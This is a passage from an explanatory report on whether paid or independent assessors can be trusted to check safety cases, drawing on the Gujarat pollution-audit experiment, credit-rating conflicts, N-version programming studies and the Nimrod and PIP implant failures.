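The emissions result is less certain than the reporting result. It depends partly on a few very dirty control plants and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. They think those readings are genuine, because the same plants had bad records and other samples from them were also high. In both groups, about 30 per cent of plants submitted no audit in a typical year, but adjusting for this hardly changed the main findings on false compliance.

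### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and re-checks, because every reformed plant got all three and the sample was too small to test them one at a time. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of these would work alone. If a plant can still choose its auditor, re-checks give the auditor only a weak reason to be accurate, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. Without re-checks, an auditor could simply keep the higher pay or return it to the plant as a discount.

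There is some evidence about the separate effects of the accuracy bonus and the re-checks. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, exactly when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but nobody randomised its timing, so another change then could have contributed. Audit firms that had recently had a re-check at one of their plants also reported more accurately at control plants, although not at reformed ones. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

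Higher pay alone was probably not the explanation. Doing the job properly cost an auditor an estimated 26,000 rupees or so more than before, while average pay rose by only 21,000. For many auditors, faking the readings would still have been more profitable if nobody had checked.

Limits on how long a firm could audit the same plant, and the threat of losing its certificate, applied before the experiment and continued to apply to the control plants. False reports were still common there, so these safeguards were not enough, though they may have prevented something worse.

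### From smokestacks to safety arguments

The experiment worked because somebody could measure the smoke again. The colleges' readings were imperfect but good enough to show which auditors were wrong. There is no comparable measurement for checking an assessor's opinion of a 300-page safety case. A second assessor might disagree, and as the German discussions of machinery showed, there may be no objective way to tell who is right. Paying assessors a bonus for agreeing with a colleague would reward conventional opinions and discourage the unusual objection that reveals a new hazard.

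A second team can repeat some of the measurements in a safety case, such as the tests of the timer and the clamp, just as it can measure smoke again. A regulator could also test assessors on practice cases with planted mistakes. These checks would catch an assessor who hadn't done the work. They would be less useful against one who worked carefully but decided every close question in the client's favor.

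Many of Gujarat's auditors seem to have invented numbers, but an assessor who leans towards the client may be sincere. Duflo and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and co-authors suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved in their clients' interests. The Gujarat experiment shows that audit firms can report more honestly when their incentives change. But the reform also weakened the tie between auditor and client, so the experiment doesn't show that someone who remains close to the client can be impartial.

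Random assignment would also be harder for safety cases than for dust measurements. Any certified firm can measure dust, but very few people understand infusion pumps, so an assessor chosen at random from all safety assessors would usually lack the right expertise. The list would have to be limited to a few specialists, who may all hope to work for the same few manufacturers.

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries. They also followed the auditors for only two years, and in a longer trial the re-checkers might have started to collude with the auditors. Still, they believe that auditors have poor incentives to tell the truth in every market for third-party audits, and in every such market they knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly. The experiment gives good reason to suspect any such arrangement, even for complicated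 work, but much less guidance on how to fix it for work of that kind.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit ratings are closer to safety assessments, because they depend on judgement and concern failures that may be years away. A rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the big American agencies earned most of their rating fees from the companies and banks whose debts they rated. This arrangement covered simple bonds and also collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which bundle loans or bonds and give some investors a better claim on the payments than others. Few investors could analyse a CDO themselves. Many CDOs with the highest ratings later lost much of their value.

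Bad forecasts don't prove bias, because an honest agency could also have failed to foresee the fall in American house prices. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that come closer to testing the effect of payment:

- Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one agency. The surveillance team, which monitored CDOs, judged them more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings. The size of the gap between them predicted later downgrades.
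- Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

Neither study was an experiment, so something other than payment might explain part of the differences. But each study compared opinions on the same debts, so neither result can come simply from one group having riskier clients. The gap was also wider where the temptation was greatest, as one would expect if fees affected the ratings.

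Rating agencies traditionally defended being paid by issuers by pointing to their reputations. If investors stopped trusting an agency, issuers would stop paying for its ratings. An agency should therefore refuse to sell a good rating, because the fee from one bond is tiny compared with the value of its reputation. This incentive should be strongest when there are only a few large agencies, each with a lot to lose.

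This argument is reasonable, and it has some support even in Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues found in separate work that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge higher prices. But such a reputation is valuable only if the customer wants accuracy, and the factories mostly wanted a report showing that they complied. Issuers likewise preferred high ratings, and investors could learn that a rating was wrong only much later, after the fee and perhaps the bonus had been paid. Duflo and colleagues conclude from recent American history that without regulatory oversight, even very concentrated markets don't reliably maintain good reporting.

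Safety assessors have even less reason than credit rating agencies to worry about their reputations. Borrowers default often enough for researchers to compare agencies, but a dangerous pump might injure only a few patients in several years, and people may blame the nurse for those injuries.

In 2008 the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to take payment upfront, so that an issuer could no longer wait to see the rating before deciding whether to pay. A manufacturer could just as easily pay its assessor in advance. But an issuer that pays upfront can still take its next bond to another agency.

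### What each remedy costs

Most of the remedies for such conflicts deal with one or two parts of independence and leave the rest alone.

| Remedy | Pressure it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A third party assigns the assessor | The search for a lenient assessor | Somebody has to know which assessors are competent, and the new one must learn about the product |
| Manufacturers pay into a common fund | The link between the opinion and the fee | Somebody has to set the fee, and if it is too low the assessor will cut corners |
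| Assessors rotate | Long, comfortable relationships | The next assessor has to start again, and useful knowledge is lost |
| A second team re-checks the work | Careless or false reports | More experts, who may be hard to find |
| Assessors are liable for harm | Indifference to mistakes | Insurance, lawsuits and opinions full of caveats |
| Public employees do the assessment | Dependence on the manufacturer's money | The state has to hire and keep scarce experts |

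Requiring manufacturers to change assessors periodically is a popular proposal, perhaps because it would change little else. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported such rotation for company auditors before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but Congress did not adopt it. An assessor who must leave after three years has less to lose from offending the current client, but still wants to be hired by the next one. Gujarat's rotation rule did not prevent widespread false reporting.

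Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when it takes a long time to learn about the client. This seems right for a safety case. A manufacturer might have the same assessor for five years, with no right to choose or dismiss them, and then get a new one. The assessor would have time to learn how the pump works and could not expect a renewal. There would also have to be some way to remove an incompetent assessor, or project leaders would face a worse version of the dilemma in Froome's account.

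A common fund for paying assessors should be combined with outside assignment. Manufacturers that pay into a fund but still choose the assessor can reward a lenient one with more work. If an outsider chooses the assessor but the manufacturer negotiates the fee, the manufacturer can punish a strict assessor by pushing the fee down. Gujarat's fund was easier to set up than most would be because the researchers raised the money and no factory had to pay into it.

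The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, mainly from lower pollution. They stress that these figures are far from definitive, and the costs include only part of what plants spent on cutting pollution. Reviewing a long safety case would cost far more than measuring smoke for three days, although preventing a recall or a death would also be worth a great deal.

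Liability depends on somebody finding the mistake. Gujarat's auditors could in theory lose their certificates for false reports, but this threat was weak while almost nobody measured the smoke again. Suing a safety assessor is even harder, because the patient's lawyers would have to show that a competent assessor would have noticed the shared sensor and that the manufacturer would have acted on the warning. Strict liability might make assessors more careful, but it might also drive the best ones into other work or lead them to avoid firm conclusions in their reports.

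Public assessors are the most independent of the manufacturer and, unlike the defence assessor, can have the power to say no. They still face other pressures, since a government that wants new jobs or weapons may be as impatient as any manufacturer to get a system approved. In its written answers after the 2020 seminar, the ISA WG noted that regulators often issue a letter of "no objection", which leaves responsibility with the duty holder. It called this reasonable in many ways, but warned that it can lead to weak regulation when a lot depends on getting a system into service.

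Independence doesn't guarantee that public assessment is good. Gujarat's High Court created the private audits because people thought government inspections had failed to enforce the pollution standards. Yet the reformed audits probably reduced pollution only because the same regulator could close the worst plants once it had credible figures.

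## Do separate groups of experts catch errors that one group misses?

A second group of experts usually finds some of the errors that one group missed, though fewer than simple arithmetic suggests. The number depends largely on how different the groups are. Two groups are disjoint if they share no members and, as far as possible, no methods, data or employer. Disjoint groups need not be independent of the manufacturer. Two departments of the pump maker could be disjoint apart from their employer, while two outside consultancies might overlap because both started from the manufacturer's hazard list and learned from the same textbook.

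There are several ways to use a second group.

| Arrangement | How it might work for the morphine pump | What the groups may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Blind second review | Another team reviews the 300-page safety case without seeing its colleagues' comments | The document, including its omissions |
| Opposing team | A team has to argue that the risk of an overdose is too high | The manufacturer's data, unless the team can run its own tests |
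| Separate teams for argument and evidence | One team writes the argument and says what needs testing, and another designs and runs the tests | The argument team's idea of what needs testing |
| Multi-legged argument | One argument relies on tests of the software, another on a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification | The specification |

A blind review is meant to stop the second team from just checking the first team's list. An opposing team does the same job as an author who writes a countercase, but has no original argument to protect. Having different teams write the argument and gather the evidence makes it harder to design a test to produce a result that supports the argument. In the nurses' study, a separate evidence team would have had less reason to retrain the two nurses and count only their second attempts.

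### Hard flaws are hard for everyone

Let θ be the chance that a group misses a particular flaw. It is small for an obvious flaw and large for a subtle one, and E[θ] is its average over all the flaws. If two similar groups work apart, both miss a given flaw with probability θ × θ. Averaged over the flaws, this is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the product of the two groups' average miss rates, as if their misses were independent. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much the flaws differ in difficulty. It is never negative, so the product understates the chance that both groups miss a flaw unless all the flaws are equally hard to find.

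Suppose, for illustration, that two groups of experts each have a 1 per cent chance of missing any flaw in the easier half and a 40 per cent chance of missing any flaw in the harder half. Each group misses 20.5 per cent of flaws on average, so if their misses were independent, 4.2 per cent of flaws would get past both. The actual figure is the average of 0.01² and 0.40², or 8.0 per cent, even if the groups never communicate. It is higher because a flaw that one group misses is probably a hard one, which gives the other group a 39 per cent chance of missing it too. A third similar group would reduce the figure to 3.2 per cent, compared with 0.9 per cent under independence.

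Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived this kind of result for systems that run several versions of a program, written by separate teams in the hope that the versions won't all fail at once. The error can be far larger than in the example above. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe an invented case in which a program fails on 0.58 per cent of its inputs on average, and two programs fail together on 0.37 per cent. That is about 110 times the rate that independence would give, because almost all the failures are on a few difficult inputs.

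Groups that use different methods may find different flaws difficult. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to this situation in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). If θA and θB are the two groups' chances of missing the same flaw, then

E[θAθB] = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if both groups tend to struggle with the same flaws and negative if each is good at what the other finds hard. The table shows the results of pairing the group in the example with different second groups.

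| Second group | Misses of flaws the first group finds easy | Misses of flaws the first group finds hard | Average miss rate | Flaws both groups miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same strengths | 1% | 40% | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Equally good at both kinds | 20.5% | 20.5% | 20.5% | 4.2% |
| Reversed strengths | 40% | 1% | 20.5% | 0.4% |
| Weaker, but different | 60% | 10% | 35% | 2.3% |

The group in the bottom row is much worse on average than a copy of the first group, but it is a more useful partner. Littlewood and colleagues similarly say that the two best methods of writing programs may make a worse pair than two inferior methods that differ more. They also warn that nobody could currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, so the 0.4 per cent is an ideal rather than a figure to plan on. With the morphine pump, software engineers would probably notice that the timer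 switches off on battery power but might never think of a visitor pressing the button. Ward nurses would probably do the reverse. Both groups could still miss that the clamp and the alarm share a sensor.

Applying these formulas to reviewers involves several assumptions:

- The groups really do work apart, so that for any given flaw, one group's miss doesn't change the other's chance of missing it.
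- The groups are typical of those a client could have hired. The formulas give averages, and a particular pair may do much better or worse.
- If only one group reports a flaw, somebody believes it and acts.
- All flaws count equally. In the software model each input counts according to how often it occurs, and a safety reviewer would want to weight flaws by the harm they could do.

*Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies a closely related model to methods of finding software faults, a task closer to reviewing a safety case than programming is. But nobody can measure θ for the flaws in a new safety case without having many groups review it. The formulas are useful for choosing a second group, but much less useful for calculating how many flaws remain.

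### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

N-version programming runs several versions of a program and takes the majority answer. Its early supporters generally assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, later a critic of safety cases, tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

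Researchers gave the same specification to 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could choose their own methods and consult any reference book, but the researchers told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same bugs from every program. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million more random inputs and compared their results with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests.

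The students' programs were good. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such inputs. The test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

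In the published counts, an average pair of programs failed together on about 13 of the million inputs. That is roughly 54 times less often than an average program failed on its own, but about 36 times more often than if the failures had been independent.

About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when the computer rounds numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, and don't think the specification was at fault. Neither distance nor experience prevented shared faults. Programs from both universities had them, and the most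 experienced real-time programmer had several in common with others.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that the programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines, that most of the students had little professional experience, and that the result might not extend to other problems. They concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than people had calculated by assuming that the versions failed independently, not that it was useless.

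### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected to the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote and answer them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said that the students in the experiment had programmed casually, that the testing was inadequate and that the problem was too small to allow much variety. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted.

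Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They admit this comparison is a little unfair, because one of those experiments may have used deliberately difficult inputs. Their answer about shared faults is stronger. In a later UCLA experiment with six programs, the critics had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance, and they thought this differed from Knight and Leveson's result. But a system fails when its programs fail on the same input, and different faults can cause this. The critics had not published a test of independence. Their specification also laid down the algorithms in such detail that Knight and Leveson thought the six designs were practically identical.

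A NASA-led group then ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. One of the critics, John Kelly, belonged to this group, and he and Knight both co-wrote its journal article, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). On independence, the evidence clearly favored Knight and Leveson. The critics could still be right that a stricter process leaves fewer shared faults, but Knight and Leveson knew of no data showing this.

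Using several groups still improved reliability on average in the experiment. When the researchers combined the programs in threes and took the majority's answer, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 to 0.00004. But Littlewood and colleagues point out that some of these trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for the most demanding systems.

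Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment with people who review safety cases. Reviewers may share more blind spots than the programmers did, because they all read the same document. They may also share fewer, because a safety case can draw on several professions and a client can pick groups from different ones.

### Two arguments for one claim

A multi-legged argument supports the same claim in two or more ways, each with its own evidence. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood compare this to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. A British defence standard suggested using logical proof for one leg and statistical testing for the other. Showing high reliability by testing alone soon requires a very large number of tests. According to Littlewood and colleagues, it takes about 4,600 tests without a failure to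 be 99 per cent confident that a safety system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, and 46,000 for once in 10,000.

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) presents a probability model of an argument with two legs, testing and verification, which both support the claim that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. The testing leg relies on an oracle, the means by which testers decide whether each result is right. The verification leg relies on the specification, since a proof that software meets a wrong specification gives little assurance. Both legs can therefore fail for the same reason if whoever misunderstood the system when writing the specification also influenced the oracle.

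The table gives three of their examples. "Doubt" is the probability that the claim is false even though all the evidence came out well.

| Example | Doubt after verification alone | Doubt after testing alone | Doubt after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the specification and oracle tend not to coincide | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.045 |
| Errors in the two tend to coincide | 0.12 | 0.074 | 0.062 |
| The second leg backfires | 0.034 | 0.0004 | 0.033 |

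In the first example, the second leg removes almost two thirds of the doubt, although multiplying the two doubts would have given 0.014. Even this improvement is probably too optimistic. Littlewood and Wright describe the association between the two kinds of error as positive, but the probabilities they print, which reproduce their results, make it negative. The probability that the specification and the oracle are both wrong is 0.10, but it would be 0.175 if the errors were independent. Littlewood and Wright expect such errors to tend to occur together in practice. If the probability that both are wrong rises to 0.25 and nothing else changes, their formula gives a doubt of about 0.09.

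In the third example, confidence in the claim is 0.999627 after 10,006 tests without a failure, but it falls to 0.9671 when the system also passes verification. With a correct specification, the system would pass verification less than 1 time in 100, but with a wrong specification it is assumed to always pass. A pass therefore makes a wrong specification much more probable. A wrong specification makes the system more likely to be dangerous. It also makes the oracle more likely to be wrong, so the tests are weaker evidence.

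Suppose a second team compares the pump's software with its specification and reports a perfect match. A match that perfect might make experienced reviewers suspect that somebody wrote the specification afterwards by describing the finished code. If they were right, the match would be worthless as evidence. If the testers had used the same specification to decide which results were correct, their finding no errors would mean little as well.

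Littlewood and Wright doubt that anyone would hold some of the beliefs in this example, such as being nearly certain beforehand that the specification is correct. They leave open whether the effect would occur when real experts judge real systems. They also found no example in which adding successful tests to a successful verification lowered confidence. The result is mainly a reason to ask what a second group's approval would look like if the group's starting point were wrong.

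### What a second group costs

The most obvious drawback of separate groups is that they need more experts. If only four available people understand the pump's flow sensor, a client can form two groups of two, but neither pair may know enough about the rest of the pump to complete a review, so one strong group may be better. In the numerical example, adding a second similar group cuts the average miss rate from 20.5 to 8.0 per cent. A single group could match this if it missed 15 per cent of the hard flaws instead of 40, which might be possible with more time or better access to the designers. In a similar dispute about software, opponents of multiple versions would rather spend the money on engineering one version well. Popov and Strigini, in *Reliability of Diverse Systems*, think the two sides can't settle this rationally until they agree on how to estimate the benefit in a given situation.

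Isolating groups can also make mistakes in the requirements harder to catch. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used different versions of software on its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, but Boeing decided against this for the 777. Separate versions would have required restrictions on communication between software engineers and system engineers, and Boeing considered that communication an important protection against such mistakes. A blind review team has the same problem if it can't ask the designers why the timer switches off. One solution is to let both groups question the designers but not each other. Knight and Leveson did something similar when they answered students' questions by email and sent the answer to everyone if a question revealed a general flaw in the specification.

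Review groups from different employers may still miss the same errors, because assessors tend to have similar degrees and use the same standards. A client can choose groups with different training, such as a team of pharmacists and nurses and a team of software engineers. Littlewood and Miller showed that when several versions of a program run side by side and one correct version is enough, the best approach is to use every available development method and spread the versions among them as evenly as possible, provided the methods are otherwise equally good. For five review groups and three professions, this would mean two groups from each of two professions and one from the third.

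Using separate groups can also make responsibility less clear. Knight and Leveson mention a suggestion that N-version systems could use mail-order software from hobbyist programmers, since voting would make up for its poor quality. Similarly, a tired expert might skip a difficult chapter of an assurance case, believing the other group will read it carefully. Each group should therefore have to say which parts of the case it checked.

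Language models may reduce some of these costs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have again begun experimenting with many versions of a program, because models have made each one much cheaper to write. Reviews could become cheaper too. But several reviews from the same model, or from models with similar training, may well miss the same flaws, and the low price might tempt a client to count them as separate opinions.

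### When the groups disagree

When two groups disagree about a fact, such as whether the timer works on battery power, they can test a pump. If they disagree about whether the clamp and the alarm are independent, each can write out its reasoning, and the dispute may end once somebody points to the shared sensor. More evidence may not settle a disagreement about how much risk is acceptable. Whoever has the authority to accept the case has to decide, preferably after reading each group's reasons in its own words.

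Majority voting is a poor way to deal with objections. Suppose three groups like the one in the numerical example review a case, and the manufacturer has to fix a flaw only if at least two of them report it. On average, 17.6 per cent of the flaws get through, hardly better than the 20.5 per cent for one group. If a single report is enough to require a fix, only 3.2 per cent get through. Voting discards the objections that only one group raises, which are the main reason for having several groups.

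Listening to every group produces more false alarms. If three groups each wrongly object to 10 per cent of the sound steps in the argument, and their mistakes are independent, together they will object to about 27 per cent of the sound steps. Someone has to sort through these objections, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes a method for ranking defeaters that could help. It considers how much a defeater would reduce confidence in the top claim, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to hold up, and how much work it would take to resolve. The shared sensor would rank near the top of the pump's list because it undermines a main safeguard and an engineer can confirm it from a circuit diagram in minutes.

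The ranking still depends on judgement, and a manufacturer that ranked the objections alone could put awkward ones at the bottom. Both groups could rank the list separately, and the regulator could look first at the items they rank very differently. Any unresolved objection should go to the regulator with the case, even if only one group supports it.

Two groups can also agree because they have made the same mistake. Some advocates of using two programs proposed running both on large numbers of test cases and treating an answer as correct whenever the programs agreed, so that nobody would have to work out the right answers. This method would have missed any fault that made both programs give the same wrong answer. If two groups approve the pump, the regulator should ask which of the manufacturer's figures and assumptions both accepted without checking.

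## How did independent checking fail for the Nimrod, PIP implants and the Boeing 737 MAX?

A defence contractor checked the Nimrod patrol aircraft, a commercial certifying body checked the PIP breast implant, and a government regulator checked the Boeing 737 MAX airliner. All three passed these outside checks before they harmed people. Inquiries and courts later examined each case in detail and found such different faults that fixing one would have done little to fix the others.

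### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The defence secretary later asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes, and the government published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in October 2009. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces its summary.

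The Review concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling, entered a bay beside one of the tanks and touched a duct carrying very hot air. The manufacturers created this danger in three steps, fitting the duct in about 1969, adding a branch for extra air conditioning in about 1979, and installing permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989.

Regulations of September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft, including those already in service. BAE Systems, the successor of the companies that had designed and modified the Nimrod, wrote the first two phases of the aircraft's safety case. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team completed the third in 2005. According to Haddon-Cave's Review, the team's share of the authorship included deciding how serious the remaining hazards were, although in a 2017 speech he described the case as entirely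 outsourced to the manufacturer.

Two organisations were supposed to check BAE's work. The project team was the customer and had to accept it, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

Both could have seen, even without any knowledge of aircraft, that the work was unfinished. BAE had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", many of them with only a vague recommendation for further work. The fire hazard from the hot duct (H73) was both open and unclassified.

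But the Review found that the project team had not read the reports carefully and that QinetiQ had not read any of them before signing the work off. QinetiQ also sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting. The project team had put a relatively junior and poorly supervised person in charge, and had failed to appoint a proper independent safety adviser to audit the case. Haddon-Cave said in his speech that the work was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

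BAE made the omission easier. At the handover meetings in 2004, it gave the impression that it had completed the task, and the Review found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. This selective disclosure was unusual because the missing information was in BAE's own reports. Hiding a bad test result can mislead even a diligent assessor, but BAE's silence could mislead only people who relied on the meetings instead of reading the reports.

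The project team then rated the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". The Review said that it plainly was not.

#### Mistakes that reading would not have caught

Someone carefully reading the safety case at a desk would have missed some of the errors. The UK government's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, describes several claims in the Nimrod safety case that did not match the aircraft.

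| What the safety case stated | What was true |
|---|---|
| A system to detect and suppress fire protected the bay. | The bay had neither. |
| Crews used the hot duct only when starting the engines. | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight, to supply the extra air conditioning. |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside. | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places, and was missing from some parts. |
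| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours. | Couplings leaked about 30 times in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006. |

An assessor could have tested the last claim with arithmetic. If the figure applied to a whole aircraft, the fleet would have had to fly about 26 million hours a year to produce a leak every fortnight, which would take some 3,000 aircraft flying day and night. If it applied to each coupling, the result is less absurd, but an assessor could still have checked the figure against the maintenance records.

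Anyone who worked on Nimrods could have corrected the statement about the duct. But none of the personnel at RAF Kinloss, where the aircraft were based, helped write the case, and very few knew it existed. It was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site in Chadderton. The people who wrote it knew the original design but lacked the operator's knowledge of what had happened to the aircraft over 30 years. Sujan and colleagues described the same division of knowledge for medical devices in hospitals.

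The hazard was also hard to find for anyone who thought of accidents as the result of broken parts. Haddon-Cave's speech calls the loss a "pure technical failure" caused by leaking fuel. The manual, drawing on the Review, says it is at least as likely as not that nothing failed. On that account, the valve released excess fuel as designed, and the fuel ran back along the fuselage to a duct that was hot by design. Analysts who considered only how each component might break would find nothing wrong, because they also needed to check where the components were in relation to each other.

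The Review blames a general belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which led the authors and checkers to think they were writing down something everyone already knew. The ministry's logistics organisation was also under pressure, with a goal of cutting its output costs by 20 per cent between 2000 and 2005/06, according to *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the Review.

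Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. This is a strong claim about what would have happened, and it has better support than most such claims, although it is easier to make once the cause is known. The hazard was already on BAE's list, earlier flights had shown that fuel could escape from the valve and get back into the fuselage, and a duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004. Even with a careful safety case, somebody would still have had to spend money on the aircraft or stop flying it. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* records BAE saying, when the Review appeared, that the cause of the accident would never finally be determined. That is true of the exact source of the fuel, but it does not excuse a report with 40 per cent of its hazards open.

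#### Who should write the next one

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but stop outsourcing them. He recommended that:

- the regulator or the armed services write and maintain them in-house
- front-line crews and maintainers have a major role
- each type of aircraft have one concise case for its whole life, owned by the regulator.

Evidence to an earlier inquiry supported his view. After the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, an assistant chief inspector of railways told Lord Cullen that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective". Another witness complained that auditors checked whether a company was following its accepted safety case but seldom asked whether the case itself was adequate.

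The government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, and Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed that figure in *Nimrod Review*, a statement issued that December. But the government accepted many of them only "in principle", and its qualifications mattered most on the question of who writes safety cases. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* prints each recommendation beside the official reply. The ministry would take over compiling safety cases, and the officers responsible for operating an aircraft would own its case once it was in service, but industry would still supply the initial design safety case. The government refused to rename safety cases "Risk Cases" because it thought a new name would cause confusion.

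It also created a regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, which started work on 1 April 2010. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD announces new Air Safety Authorty* (2009) quotes a senior RAF officer on the need to separate regulation and audit from the people who deliver aircraft to operations. The authority audits safety cases throughout an aircraft's life but does not own them. The government's version seems better than the recommendation on this point, because a regulator that owned the safety case would have to judge its own argument.

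In 2012 the audit panel found the new regulations in place and said that crews and maintainers were increasingly involved. It also thought that the division of ownership between the design and operational stages might need to be clearer, and it had not examined in detail whether safety cases had become any shorter. The authority had never been fully staffed. Most of this is evidence that new rules existed two years later, which doesn't establish whether another H73 would be caught.

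### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, made silicone breast implants that about 300,000 women worldwide received before French regulators stopped sales in March 2010. PIP had filled many of the implants with industrial silicone not approved for use in the body.

EU law required a notified body to approve such implants before a company could sell them. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a member state designates to assess products. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, and paid its fees, as was usual in this market.

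PIP wrote the documents that TÜV Rheinland checked. These described PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for buying materials, making implants and testing them. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class in 2003, TÜV Rheinland also had to examine a design file, which named a medical-grade gel from the American supplier NuSil. An implant made to that design would have been acceptable, so a reviewer could study the file carefully and find nothing wrong with the gel.

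According to the facts before the EU Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland also visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, announcing each visit in advance. It did not examine PIP's business records or have any implants tested. The directive then in force allowed notified bodies to make unannounced visits and carry out tests, but did not clearly oblige them to do either.

The notice gave PIP time to prepare. Jean-Claude Mas, the founder, told French police that he had ordered his staff to hide the truth from TÜV Rheinland. Employees removed the containers of industrial silicone and related papers before the auditors came, and showed them records that referred to the approved gel. Mas went to prison for fraud, and TÜV Rheinland took part in the criminal trial as one of PIP's victims.

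The FDA inspected PIP's factory in 2000 and sent the company a warning letter about serious deviations in how it made saline implants. Those contain salt water, so the inspection could not have revealed the gel fraud, but anyone who knew of the letter had a reason to examine the company more closely. The fraud came to light a decade later, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures and French inspectors went to the plant.

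Two simple checks could have exposed PIP's use of unapproved gel much earlier. A laboratory could have analysed the gel from a finished implant, and an auditor could have compared what PIP bought with what it sold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory sells 100,000 implants a year and each holds 0.3 litres of gel, so it needs at least 30,000 litres. If its invoices show 5,000 litres from the approved supplier, the other 25,000 litres came from somewhere else. A company can forge invoices, but it then has to keep them consistent with its bank records and the supplier's accounts.

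An expert group for England's health service, led by Sir Bruce Keogh, concluded in 2012 that PIP implants were about two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands. It found no good evidence that the gel was toxic or caused lasting disease. Many women nevertheless had a second operation to remove the implants.

#### What did TÜV Rheinland owe the patients?

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for 40,000 euros. She argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what the directive required, and the EU court answered in February 2017 in *Schmitt* (C-219/15).

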